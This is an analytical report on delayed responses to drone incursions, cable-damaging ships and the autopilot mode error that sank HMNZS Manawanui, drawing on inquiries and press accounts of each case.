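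After this attack, the air force commander ordered wider warnings, even if this meant more false alarms. Two months later, another Houthi drone struck a penthouse in Yavne without setting off a siren. The first official explanation was that the military had detected the drone only intermittently and so could not predict its route, according to METIS's *UAV event in Israel on Mon 9th December 2024* (2024). The next day, the air force's inquiry found instead that the sirens had stayed off in error because nobody had classed the drone as hostile, i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV* reported.

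The air force had been suspicious enough to act in other ways. It used electronic warfare against the drone near Ashdod and scrambled a fighter, according to Ynet's *Following drone strike on central Israel apartment, IDF considers retaliation against Houthis*. A helicopter and air-defence systems were also ready to intercept it, Israel National News reported. The air force held fire because it could not track the object continuously and thought it might be a civilian aircraft. Those were good reasons not to shoot, but a siren would not have endangered a civilian aircraft. The inquiry therefore recommended broad warnings even when operators cannot clearly classify an aircraft as hostile.

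The first explanation may still describe a real difficulty, since intermittent tracking could have made it hard to choose which towns to warn. Warning a wider area would have solved this. No one was hurt in Yavne, but only because of where the drone struck.

The same failure happened again in September 2025, when a Houthi drone hit Ramon Airport in southern Israel. The air force had detected the drone but not classed it as hostile, so neither the alert nor the interception systems activated, according to Ynet's *IDF*. The military found no sign of a technical malfunction. Israel National News reported that the air force shot down three other drones near the Egyptian border at the same time. The operators may again have faced several threats at once.

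### Port Shuaiba: no alert to check

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. The drone, a jet-powered Shahed, dived vertically onto the headquarters there. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (Anews, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the Army's findings as telling the Washington Post that "none of the sensors picked it up". The Army's report, which the Associated Press obtained in December, also states that neither radar nor other defences detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before impact.

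The soldiers' first warning was an unfamiliar sound from the drone, which they heard for about ten seconds before the explosion, KJLH reported. The worked example allows twice as long just to broadcast an order. Unless an unpublished sensor record contradicts the Army's finding, detection failed and operators had no alert to verify, so no improvement in how they noticed or verified alerts could have saved these soldiers.

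Trust in automation may still have contributed to the deaths. Alarms had sent the soldiers to bunkers several times since 10 pm the day before, most recently at 7 am. At about 9:38, loudspeakers announced an all-clear, and the soldiers took off their helmets and other protective gear and went back to work. The drone struck about 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

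An empty screen should reassure people less when the sensors are more likely to miss a drone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a drone is on its way. If the sensors would already have detected 90% of such drones, an empty screen lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would have detected only half, it lowers the chance to about 5%. If they cannot detect that kind of drone, the chance remains 10%, however long the screen stays empty.

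The all-clear may have been correct when it was given. A drone flying at 330 km/h, the speed of Russia's jet-powered Geran-3, covers 110 km in 20 minutes, and the port is about 104 km from the Iranian border. The drone may therefore still have been over Iran, or on the ground, when the soldiers left the bunkers. The assumption that another alarm would sound if a new attack came proved wrong.

Soldiers had some reason to doubt that assumption. The night before, they had seen small four-rotor drones hovering over the port, some of which exploded nearby. Some soldiers believed the drones were being used to test the defences and observe how people reacted to alarms, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. One officer reported the drones to his superiors but knew of no action that followed. Troops could not have stayed in bunkers indefinitely,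 but they could have kept their protective gear on, and fewer of them could have worked in the same building.

Survivors reject the report's conclusion that the Army made "every effort" to prevent casualties. In sworn statements, several described failed attempts to get a counter-drone system, and one said the Army had told them it was "not a priority" for the site. Another said the Army had refused overhead cover for the tin-roofed operations centre because a different location needed the materials more. According to WSOC-TV, the only US air defence for the port was a Patriot missile system more than 16 km away, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones.

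The Army's account differs on several of these points. Investigators found that Port Shuaiba had several drone-defence systems, according to Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait*. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw US military logistics in the region, told them the site had adequate bunkers, upgraded bunker doors and blast walls, and that the unit had practised for aerial attacks. But a soldier told the investigators that his bunker had no doors and that he knew of no air defence at the port.

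The two sides also disagree about whether commanders should have expected an attack. According to the report, planners moved troops to the port because they thought Iran was unlikely to strike a commercial site. Soldiers told reporters they had seen intelligence before the war that put the port on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Writing to the head of US Central Command, US Senator Baldwin (2026) cited press reports that the unit's own assessments had found the port unsuitable. She contrasted soldiers' accounts of being refused equipment with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that no request had been denied "at any level".

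Survivors and bereaved families have an interest in finding someone responsible, but the Army was also judging its own commanders. Army Central, which had refused Tower 22's request for air defences, initiated the investigation into Port Shuaiba. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress in November and has called for an outside inquiry. The Army's report recommends no disciplinary action, and more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages are blank.

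These objections concern decisions made before the drone took off, including where to put the headquarters and how to protect it, and none contradicts the finding that the sensors missed the drone. A stronger roof might have saved lives even without an alert. Military briefers told families that the drone's new technology had made it "undetectable" at the time. The Houthis had made a similar claim about the drone they used against Tel Aviv, which Israeli radar did detect, but that does not establish what suitable equipment could have detected at Port Shuaiba. The vertical dive might explain why nobody had warning in the final seconds, but not why no sensor detected the drone on its way to the port.

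## Violations of airspace and waters: where the response time goes

When a drone strays over a border in peacetime, the army may rely on a civil emergency service to warn residents and on allied pilots to shoot it down. Both can be slow. On 7 May 2026, two drones that Ukraine had launched at targets in Russia hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, a town in eastern Latvia about 40 km from the Russian border. The tanks they damaged were empty and nobody was hurt, but residents received a warning only after both drones had struck.

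### Rēzekne: a warning on hold

The Latvian television programme *Nekā personīga* reconstructed the night from official sources, and the news sites BB.LV and Lasi.lv published its account. At about 3 am, army radars picked up suspicious objects that might have been approaching Latvia. The system could not determine whether they were drones, and the army lost track of them. At 3:24, a drone hit a fuel tank near the centre of Rēzekne.

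Within minutes, three people called the State Fire and Rescue Service to report an explosion. The fire service also sends Latvia's cell broadcasts, emergency messages to every mobile phone in a chosen area. At 3:36, while firefighters were still looking for the explosion site, the army asked the service to warn five municipalities, including Rēzekne. The two duty officers then agreed by telephone to wait until firefighters had checked the possible sites.

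At 3:41, the fire service told the army that it had not found the site but had the warning ready. A few minutes later, the army's duty officer postponed the warning indefinitely because no data showed a drone crossing the border. The two services had no further contact for about 20 minutes.

Soon after 4:00, sensors near the border registered more possible threats. The army ordered a warning for the municipalities of Balvi and Ludza, but not for Rēzekne, and the fire service sent it three minutes later. At 4:18, a second drone hit the same depot, in view of firefighters who were still searching for the first explosion. The firefighters reached the depot at about 4:32. Rēzekne's warning went out at 4:43, which was 79 minutes after the first strike and 25 minutes after the second.

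The army was waiting for firefighters to find wreckage in the dark, while the fire service was waiting for the army to say that a warning did not depend on finding it. The fire service's head, Mārtiņš Baltmanis, defended exchanging information before a warning, but admitted that his staff would have sent this one if the army officer had insisted. The commander of the armed forces, Kaspars Pudāns, said that the officer had relied on the fire service's report that nobody had confirmed a crash. The officer's only other information concerned possible Ukrainian drones outside Latvia.

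The officer also gave too much weight to the lack of a radar track, which, as at Port Shuaiba, was weak evidence that there was no drone. If the reports of an explosion and the intelligence about Ukrainian attacks implied a one-in-two chance that a drone had come down, and the radars miss half of such drones, the lack of a track would lower that chance only to one in three, which is arguably still high enough to justify a text message.

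An immediate warning at 3:36 would have come too late for the first drone, but it would have reached Rēzekne about 39 minutes before the second. To warn people of the first drone, the army would have had to act on the ambiguous objects or detect the crossing. A drone flying at 150 to 200 km/h covers 40 km in 12 to 16 minutes. Sending the message took three minutes, so the army would have had roughly ten minutes to decide.

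The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, said there was "a lot of information every night" and the army could hardly trigger the warning system "every minute", according to The Baltic Times' *Silina dissatisfied with delayed cell broadcast message over drone incident in Rezekne* (2026). Residents might well have learned to ignore the messages if there were frequent false alarms. But by 3:36 the army had already judged the danger serious enough to request a warning, and people in Rēzekne had heard an explosion.

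### What the radars had recorded

Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the army had detected. The day after the strike, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) stated that radars had identified drones entering the country. According to a briefing by the EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, Brigadier General Egils Leščinskis said the same, and added that the armed forces had held fire because they could not rule out harm to civilians or infrastructure. But Pudāns said that the sensors had not registered the first drone and that the radars had shown no target, European Pravda (2026) reported.

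These statements may partly concern different aircraft. At least three drones entered Latvia that night, and one turned back to Russia. The armed forces accept that their radars also missed the second drone to hit the depot, although NATO pilots saw it. That leaves the third drone as the one the radars may have identified at the time.

Pudāns later said, "that night we did not see", but added that the drones' paths had since become visible. Analysts had combined data from several sensors with the crash site and the systems' stored recordings. They concluded that the surveillance systems had captured some data, and the army began checking whether it had not appeared on the operator's screen or the operator had not noticed it.

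If the screen did not show the data, the cause was probably a filter or the way the system combined sensor data. If the operator missed it, the display or the workload may have been at fault. In either case, automation could have caused part of the delay. But a faint track is much easier to find once its end point is known, and data that make sense only when the crash site is known would have been of little use at 3 am. According to BB.LV's report of her interview, defence ministry official Guna Gavrilko said on 19 May that the surveillance systems had not worked as they should and that operators had not identified the threat in time, which leaves both explanations open.

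Gaps in coverage also contributed. Even over flat ground, a radar on a 10-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres beyond about 42 km, because the Earth's curve hides it, and woods and hills shorten that distance. Glen Grant, a former British defence attaché in Latvia, said that the country had few radars and had given Ukraine much of the hand-held equipment its troops used to spot drones, according to *Late warnings and a minister’s fall* (Skujins, 2026). Latvia had also arranged its defences in a line along the border. Pudāns told Latvian Television that units were in position that night but the drones "flew the other way", Jauns.lv's Russian edition reported.

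An internal inquiry that ended in July mainly examined whether communication channels and procedures suited the intensity of the threat, and how well the services had worked together, according to Jauns.lv's *Noslēgusies izmeklēšana par dronu incidentu, kas maksāja amatu Sprūdam. Kas tajā secināts?* It found "certain shortcomings" and recommended better procedures and exchange of information, which the services are to test in exercises. Nobody faced disciplinary action. The report is classified because it draws on classified documents and operating procedures, so the public still does not know whether the operator could have seen the drones.

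The political consequences came much faster. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa demanded Sprūds's resignation, and he stepped down on 10 May. She replaced him with an army colonel, Raivis Melnis, without consulting Sprūds's party, the Progressives, according to ČT24's *Lotyšská premiérka Siliňová rezignuje*. The party withdrew its support, the government lost its majority, and Siliņa resigned on 14 May. Lrytas' *Latvijoje patvirtinta nauja premjero A. Kulbergo vadovaujama vyriausybė* (2026) reports that parliament confirmed the second government of her successor, Andris Kulbergs, on 17 November.

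The late warning started this crisis but does not fully explain it. A Latvian member of the European Parliament told Skujins that the approaching campaign for October's election had played a significant role in Sprūds's departure. Breaking Defense's *Latvian defense minister resigns, following lagging response to drone incursions* (2026) also raises that possibility.

### Galați: tracked for ten minutes

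Three weeks later, Romanian forces were far better prepared for a drone but still did not shoot it down. As Russia attacked Ukrainian ports on the Danube on the night of 29 May, Romania sent up two F-16 fighters at 1:19 am, with authority to fire, according to Romania Insider's *Ukraine war*. A helicopter supported them.

Radar detected the drone at 1:46, when it was still over Ukraine, 19 km east of Reni. It entered Romania at 1:52, flew about 10 km and disappeared from radar at 1:56, as Brigadier General Gheorghe Maxim explained in HotNews.ro's *MApN explică de ce nu a fost doborâtă drona care a lovit blocul din Galați*. It then exploded on the roof of an apartment block in Galați. Two people suffered minor injuries and about 70 had to leave the building. Residents of three counties received phone warnings during the incident.

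Maxim said in Adevărul's *Generalul Gheorghe Maxim explică de ce armata nu a neutralizat drona din Galați* that Romania is at peace and may not legally fire a projectile that enters Ukrainian airspace. That left four minutes, which he called extremely short for detecting, identifying and classifying a target and deciding to fire. But the law restricted only firing, and the drone had been detected six minutes earlier, so the crews could have started identifying it before it crossed the border.

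The usable window was shorter than four minutes, because the drone had to come down outside the city. The defence minister, Radu Miruță, pointed out that Galați begins about 10 km from where the drone crossed the border. He said in Secunda TV's *De ce nu a fost doborâtă drona militară rusească* that a drone hit by an F-16's missile could fall in the city centre and do more damage than if it had not been hit. The crews also did not know whether the drone carried a warhead or was a decoy. Maxim concluded that they had no real opportunity to engage it safely.

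Ground-based guns and missiles might have offered a better chance, but according to Maxim the available ones reached only 1.5 to 6 km. In peacetime, the army also needs the consent of landowners and local authorities to place them. Miruță blamed years of neglect and expected modern systems to arrive in 2027 and 2028. Faster operators would have made little difference at Galați, because the obstacles were the law, the closeness of the city and the lack of a suitable weapon.

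### Two shootdowns in Romania and a miss over Lithuania

On 24 July, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone that had been in the country's airspace for more than 80 minutes. By then the drone was over 200 km from where radar had first detected it, according to *De ce nu a fost doborâtă drona mai repede* (Cozmei, 2026). The next day, radar detected another drone at 8:22 am and an F-16 shot it down at 8:30, ten kilometres west of Sfântu Gheorghe (Lidovky.cz, 2026).

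Time in the air is a poor measure of performance unless one knows how much of it the pilots spent looking for the drone, identifying it or waiting for open ground, so these times alone don't show that the second response was ten times better. The eight-minute case does show that all the steps can be completed quickly when conditions allow. NATO's usual figure for getting an alert pilot airborne is about 15 minutes, so the crew must have been unusually ready.

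In Latvia, crews lost time keeping interceptor drones away from allied fighters. In early November, they spotted a drone and sent an interceptor drone after it, but did not bring it down. In nra.lv's *Melnis atklāj, kāpēc neizdevās notriekt Latvijā ielidojušo dronu* (2026), Melnis, still defence minister, blamed procedures and perhaps a lack of experience. Allied fighters were also used against drones, and coordinating to keep them safe had taken time. He said interceptor teams would now have more power to act on their own, but the command centre could stop them if an allied aircraft came too close. He had also removed some of the extra safeguards Latvia had imposed on itself.

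Two days after Melnis spoke, on the night of 11 November, a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus. The Lithuanian military noticed it at about 1:20 am. The drone crossed briefly into Poland, turned back and flew north, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. NATO fighters tried twice to shoot it down. One missile missed and fell near Biržai, in northern Lithuania. Jauns.lv's *NATO iznīcinātājam, kas ar otro raķeti mēģinājis notriekt dronu virs Lietuvas, radušās tehniskas problēmas* reported that on the second attempt the fighter had a technical problem and landed with its missile still attached.

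A drone then crossed Latvia with NATO fighters following it and flew on into Estonia. Officials had not established whether it was the one the fighters had fired at, according to the Latvian site Press.lv. Nobody reported shooting it down. UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone* reports that all three states warned residents, so this time people had time to take shelter even though the interception failed.

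The first official explanation was again incomplete. The head of Lithuania's crisis centre suggested that the fighters had held fire because of bad weather or safety concerns, according to Yeni Şafak's *NATO jets scrambled after Lithuania drone alerts*, but the missile debris showed that they had fired.

The table shows where each response lost time or failed.

| Case | Sensing | Classification | Coordination | Rules and safety | Engagement |
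|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rēzekne, first drone | Radars lost the objects seen at about 3:00 | System could not tell what they were | Army and fire service put the warning on hold after the strike | Officer wanted evidence of a border crossing | No attempt |
| Rēzekne, second drone | Radars missed it; pilots saw it | No delay reported | First warning left out Rēzekne | Conditions for firing not met | No attempt |
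| Galați | Tracked for 10 minutes | Armed drone or decoy unclear | Pilots already had authority | No firing into Ukraine; danger to the city | No attempt |
| Romania, 24 July | First detected over 200 km away | Not published | Not published | Not published | Shot down after more than 80 minutes |
| Romania, 25 July | Detected at 8:22 | No delay reported | No delay reported | No delay reported | Shot down at 8:30 |
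| Baltic crossing, 11 November | Noticed at about 1:20 | Dozens of smugglers' balloons also on radar | No delay reported | Early account cited weather or safety | One missile missed; second attempt failed |

Rēzekne is the only case with good evidence that people lost time because of what an automated system had or had not shown them. In the other cases, the published facts either point to safety, law or weapons as reasons for the delay, or do not allow a judgement.

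### Why pilots have to look first

NATO's fighters over the Baltic states may fire only if a pilot has identified the target by eye and firing would certainly not endanger civilians, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence. The pilots who saw the second drone near Rēzekne judged that it did not meet all the conditions. Pilots decide this independently of the Latvian army.

On radar, a large drone can resemble a light aircraft whose transponder is switched off or broken. An observer close by can usually tell them apart by checking for a cockpit and windows. The international convention on civil aviation bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, a rule they added after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. A wrong decision to fire cannot be reversed, whereas most stray drones come down without hurting anyone.

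Identification is slow partly because fighters are much faster than drones. A fighter flying at 400 km/h gains 61 metres a second on a drone flying at 180 km/h. If the pilot can make out the drone's shape from 300 metres, he or she sees it for about five seconds on each pass. Infrared cameras extend that distance, but cloud can block them, and at night the pilot must also avoid hitting the drone or the ground.

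The method works in good conditions. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 visually identified a drone over Estonia and shot it down with one missile, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Press Conference Provides Information on the Situation in Latvian Airspace* (2026). Fighters also searched Latvian airspace that day after sensors detected a possible threat, but found nothing. On 8 June, the army announced a possible threat at 9:18, and French fighters destroyed a drone over Latvia 47 minutes later, at 10:05 (LRT, *Lithuania-based French NATO fighter jets shoot down a drone over Latvia*, 2026; BB.LV, *The wreckage of the downed drone in the Rezekne region has not been found*, 2026).

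Governments on NATO's eastern border have pressed for faster decisions. In 2024, after a Russian drone crashed in Latvia, Lithuania's defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said NATO headquarters first assessed whether there was enough evidence that a target was a hostile drone and not a lost aircraft. He wanted that procedure speeded up, the Ukrainian site Kurs reported. After Rēzekne, Pudāns discussed with senior NATO commanders whether to relax the conditions for firing. He acknowledged that Latvia, as the host country, would have to accept more risk. One such risk is that a missile misses its target and falls to the ground, as happened near Biržai.

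A state could relax the identification rule without relaxing the rule on falling debris. An aircraft that has flown a straight course from a battlefield at 180 km/h, on a night when Ukraine is known to be attacking Russia, is very unlikely to be a lost private plane. But shooting it down over a town is just as dangerous, however certain its identity. At Galați, a pilot who was certain of the drone's identity would still have faced that problem.

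### What a slow response costs a state

Public trust suffers most visibly. Residents of Rēzekne heard explosions before they received a message warning them of the danger. People may stop relying on warnings if they learn that they come late, just as they do when many warnings are false. The Latvian armed forces have since begun to warn residents even when they have not confirmed a border violation, which reduces late warnings but may increase false ones. The political crisis shows that voters and parties cared about the delay, but nobody appears to have measured whether residents now respond differently to warnings.

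The effect on deterrence is harder to establish. A state deters intruders by making them expect to fail or be punished, and slow responses weaken that expectation. But deterrence cannot prevent a drone from straying by accident. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had deliberately used electronic warfare to divert the drones that hit Rēzekne (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). If he is right, each incident may help Russia learn where radars have gaps and how long the defenders take to respond. However, Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, and jamming can send a drone off course without anyone choosing where it goes. Another drone arrived the day after Romania's shootdown on 24 July, but one case is weak evidence about deterrence either way.

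Delay also deprives a state of evidence about who was responsible. Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires to protest before it had confirmed where the Rēzekne drones came from. Three days after the strike, Sybiha acknowledged that the drones were Ukrainian. Latvia's protest remained accurate because it had blamed Russia's war for the incident, whereas a direct accusation that Russia had launched the drones would have been false.

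Russia made use of the uncertainty. Its foreign intelligence service claimed on 19 May that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states, and threatened Latvia with "just retribution", according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. Latvia denied the claim. A complete radar track helps in such a dispute because it can show that a drone came from outside.

Latvia sometimes cannot establish what happened to a drone after it entered the country's airspace. BB.LV's *Latvia's National Armed Forces No Longer Search for Drones* (2026) reports that after a drone arrived from Belarus on 21 May, sensors recorded neither its departure nor a crash, and the army could only assume that one or the other had happened. The problem was more serious in Copenhagen, where police could not establish that there had been any drones.

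A successful interception also does not guarantee evidence. Searchers never found the wreckage of the drone that French fighters destroyed on 8 June. At Galați, where nobody fired, investigators identified the drone as a Russian-made Geran-2. A state that wants proof therefore needs to keep tracking a drone until it comes down, whether or not anyone shoots at it.

### Ship-tracking alerts at sea

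At sea, the comparable problem is a ship that drags its anchor across a cable or pipeline. Ships move slowly, so coastal states have far more time to act but much less authority to stop them.

Authorities follow most large ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A transmitter on board broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course by radio, every few seconds when the ship is under way. Shore stations and satellites receive the messages, and software plots each ship as a track. International rules require the equipment on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, and on all passenger ships. Because the ship reports its own position, a crew can switch the transmitter off or send false data. Interference with satellite navigation, which is common in the Gulf of Finland, can also make a ship appear in the wrong place when its crew has done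 nothing wrong.

Anomaly-detection software compares each track with normal traffic. It may raise an alert if a ship leaves its usual lane, stops transmitting, or slows down near a cable for no obvious reason. A dragging anchor tends to slow a ship and pull it off course, but so do engine trouble and bad weather. In January 2025, the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, activated Nordic Warden. The system uses AI to combine AIS with other data and estimate the risk from each ship in selected areas.

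As with drones, most such alerts will be false. If 100 ships a day pass over a cable and 2% of them behave oddly for harmless reasons, the system will give 730 false alerts a year and perhaps one real one. An operator can check each alert with little effort by calling the ship on the radio and asking the crew to look at the anchor. A ship travelling at 10 knots takes 32 minutes to cover 10 km, which leaves time for several calls. A patrol boat at 25 knots could cover 25 km in the same time.

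In the three main Gulf of Finland cases, the damaged pipeline or cable gave the first clear sign of trouble, and the time from that sign to boarding has fallen.

| Case | First sign of damage | Boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Balticconnector gas pipeline | Shortly before 2 am on 8 October 2023 | Ship left the region before investigators boarded it |
| *Eagle S* | 12:26 pm on 25 December 2024 | About 12 hours later |
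| *Fitburg* | Early morning on 31 December 2025 | Same day |

When pressure fell in the Balticconnector pipeline between Finland and Estonia, operators noticed quickly and closed the valves, but they could not tell from the pressure which ship was responsible. Finnish police did not announce until 20 October that they were focusing on the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a container ship registered in Hong Kong, which by then had left the Baltic and was heading for the Arctic. Examining the seabed with divers and underwater cameras had taken time, and on 24 October investigators raised a large anchor from near the pipeline. They could use AIS records to place the ship at the scene much earlier, but not to prove what had broken the pipe.

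On 25 December 2024, the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed while the tanker *Eagle S* was passing over it. A Finnish patrol vessel reached the tanker, and the authorities directed the ship into Finnish territorial waters, where police and border guards boarded it by helicopter shortly after midnight. Finnish prosecutors said the tanker had dragged its anchor for about 90 km and also damaged four telecommunications cables. Even at 10 knots, that distance takes almost five hours. An alert about the ship's speed, followed by an inspection of its anchor, might have saved some of the cables.

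The boarding came in time to prevent more damage. Risto Lohi, of Finland's National Bureau of Investigation, told Reuters that the ship had been threatening a second power cable and the Balticconnector when the authorities seized it. A year later, after a fault in a telecommunications cable between Helsinki and Tallinn, the Finnish Border Guard found the cargo ship *Fitburg* with its anchor chain in the water. It ordered the crew to raise the anchor and bring the ship into Finnish waters.

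Better software may have contributed to these faster responses, but the cases do not prove it. After the Balticconnector incident, Finnish authorities knew what to look for and had vessels ready. The *Eagle S* and the *Fitburg* were still nearby when the authorities began looking for a culprit.

The law limits what a prompt response can achieve. A state has full sovereignty over its territorial sea, which normally extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. In the exclusive economic zone beyond it, the state controls resources such as fish and gas, but foreign ships have freedom of navigation. Finland and Estonia left a corridor of this zone through the middle of the Gulf of Finland, so ships can reach Russian ports without entering either country's territorial sea. Cables and pipelines between the two countries have to cross this corridor.

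In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges against the captain and two officers of the *Eagle S*. The damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial sea, and the court treated it as an incident of navigation. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the state where the ship is registered or the home state of the accused may prosecute such an incident. The ship's later entry into Finnish waters made the boarding easier but did not give the court jurisdiction over the earlier damage. Prosecutors appealed the ruling.

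The response to the Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* was quick but then stalled for legal reasons. After two Baltic cables failed on 17 and 18 November 2024, Danish naval vessels reached the ship within about two days and watched it for a month while it lay at anchor in international waters between Denmark and Sweden. Chinese investigators boarded on 19 December with observers from Sweden, Germany, Finland and Denmark. China did not let the Swedish prosecutor take part, and the ship sailed two days later.

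## Ships and aircraft whose crews took over too late

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa, although its engines and steering were working. The crew had been trying to turn away for three minutes, but nobody on the bridge realised the ship was on autopilot. The late responses described so far were to outside objects, such as a drone or a ship near a cable. On the *Manawanui* and in three other disasters, the people in charge misunderstood the state of their own equipment.

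### Mode errors

Many controls have different effects in different modes. Moving a ship's thruster levers turns it under manual control, but may not in autopilot, when a computer points the thrusters to hold a set heading. Someone who acts as if an automated system were in one mode when it is in another makes a mode error. The psychologist Donald Norman described this error in a 1981 classification of everyday slips. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it among airline pilots, who sometimes lost track of which autopilot mode was active, particularly after the automation had changed mode without a pilot's command.

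A mode error can go unnoticed for a long time because the wrong mode often produces the right behaviour. A ship on a straight course moves the same way whether a person or an autopilot is steering. The difference appears only when the crew wants something the active mode will not do, and by then the danger may be close.

The crew must then work out why the controls have no effect. People who are sure they gave the right command tend to conclude that the machinery has failed and look for a fault instead of checking the mode. Drivers in the takeover experiments usually had an alarm to prompt them, but an autopilot holding its set course has no fault to trigger one.

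### HMNZS Manawanui: full astern in autopilot

The *Manawanui* was surveying uncharted water near Sinalei Reef before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders in Samoa. It sailed along parallel lanes while its sonar measured the depth. Two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push in any direction, drove and steered the ship.

The New Zealand Defence Force's final report on the loss, *Court of Inquiry*, reconstructs the evening from bridge conversation and thruster movements stored on the voyage data recorder. Both thrusters followed the levers under manual control, but in autopilot the port thruster stayed in line with the hull while the starboard one steered. The Court used this difference to work out that the ship had switched between autopilot and manual control four times in the nine minutes up to 18:13. Its published timeline does not record anyone announcing the changes.

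| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | Ship turns under manual control to a heading of 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:13:08 | Ship goes back into autopilot |
| 18:14:47 | Officer of the watch moves the controls to turn right, but the heading stays at 340° |
| 18:15:20 | Alarm sounds on the electronic chart, and nobody comments |
| 18:15:57 | Officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | Officer orders both thrusters astern at 80% power |
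| 18:16:55 | Supervisor calls the captain to the bridge |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with both thrusters still pushing ahead |
| 18:17:20 | Captain arrives |
| 18:17:59 | Ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Crew disengages the autopilot |

The officer of the watch, who had charge of the ship, and the supervisor beside him believed that they had lost control of the thrusters. They had some reason to expect a thruster fault, because a defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and at 18:13:36 they had been discussing what to do if machinery broke down. The Court found no evidence of a steering failure or a loss of power.

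The crew's attempts to stop the ship increased its speed from about 6 knots to 10.7, or from 185 metres a minute to 330. In autopilot, the thrusters responded to the demand for more power but not to the new direction, so a command for full power astern produced full power ahead.

Several cues pointed to the ship being in autopilot. The thrusters were not at the angles the officer had ordered, and the ship was holding 340° steadily in a strong wind. Even without understanding these cues, the crew could have regained steering by following the emergency card for a thruster control failure, which they wrongly believed they had. The card's first action was to switch from autopilot to manual control. According to NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), nobody checked that the ship was in manual control.

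The ship hit the reef 3 minutes 12 seconds after it first failed to turn. The officer took 70 seconds to report a steering problem, and the supervisor called the captain about a minute later. The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the impact and heard that the engines were at full astern and the ship was not stopping. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the thrusters responded within about 20 seconds. The crew would have needed to do this somewhat before the impact to leave time for the ship to turn or stop, but they spent almost all of the delay diagnosing the problem.

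Other officers joined the captain after the grounding, and at least two of them had the navy's endorsement for that type of ship, but their presence did not speed up the takeover. They tried the backup controls and got no response. The officer of the watch had shut down the engines at 18:18:23, which also kept the thrusters from responding and may have helped to hide the original cause. Someone asked, "do you want to take it out of auto now?" at 18:27:34, when the ship had been stuck for about eight minutes.

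According to the final report, the ship travelled 365 metres after first touching the reef. The interim summary gave 635 metres, which a ship slowing from 10.7 knots could not have covered in the 90 seconds before it stopped. At 18:46 the captain ordered preparations to abandon ship, a decision the Court considered correct. All 75 people aboard survived. The *Manawanui* caught fire, capsized and sank the next day. The ship and the clean-up cost about NZ$120 million, according to PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other navy officers charged over sinking* (2026).

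### Twelve contributing factors

The Court named three direct causes: the ship was heading towards land, the bridge team no longer realised it was in autopilot, and they mistook this for a thruster failure and then did not follow the card. The Court also listed twelve factors that had made the accident more likely. It chose not to look for a single root cause because that would have hidden how the other problems interacted.

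| Factor | What the Court found |
|---|---|
| Training and experience | The captain and supervisor lacked the required endorsement for the ship. The officer of the watch had one but had not completed the courses for it. |
| Supervision | Nobody had clearly defined the supervisor's role, and he did not understand the ship well enough to oversee the officer. |
| Distraction | The supervisor asked the officer a question while the ship was close to danger. |
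| Haste | Time pressure affected the survey, though proper planning could have avoided it. |
| Survey planning | The survey leader was new to the role and not qualified to plan the task. Her team produced no written plan despite weeks of notice. |
| Orders and procedures | Some did not exist, and others contradicted one another. |
| Violations | People departed from existing orders, including the navigation manual. |
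| Risk management | The crew did not adequately identify, discuss or reduce the risks of the survey. |
| Preparation of the ship | The ship had missed three key stages of preparation and had not completed a full work-up since entering service. |
| Operational release | The Court found no evidence that the navy had approved the ship for surveying. |
| Leadership | Those responsible for readiness, planning and risk assessment did this work inadequately. |
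| "Hollowness" | The navy was short of qualified people. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45. |

Training, supervision and distraction are the factors most directly relevant to the slow diagnosis. The officer said that the supervisor's question had distracted him. If he meant the conversation at 18:13:36, it began 28 seconds after the ship went back into autopilot, when he might otherwise have committed the change to memory. The Court thought that the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have chosen a better moment to ask it.

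Most of the other factors left the crew less time to respond by bringing an unprepared ship close to a reef without a navigation plan. At 6 knots, a ship covers a tenth of a nautical mile every minute, so turning half a mile farther out would have given the crew about five more minutes. That alone might not have saved the ship, since the crew took almost 13 minutes to find the problem. But they spent most of that time dealing with a grounding, and might have found it sooner in open water.

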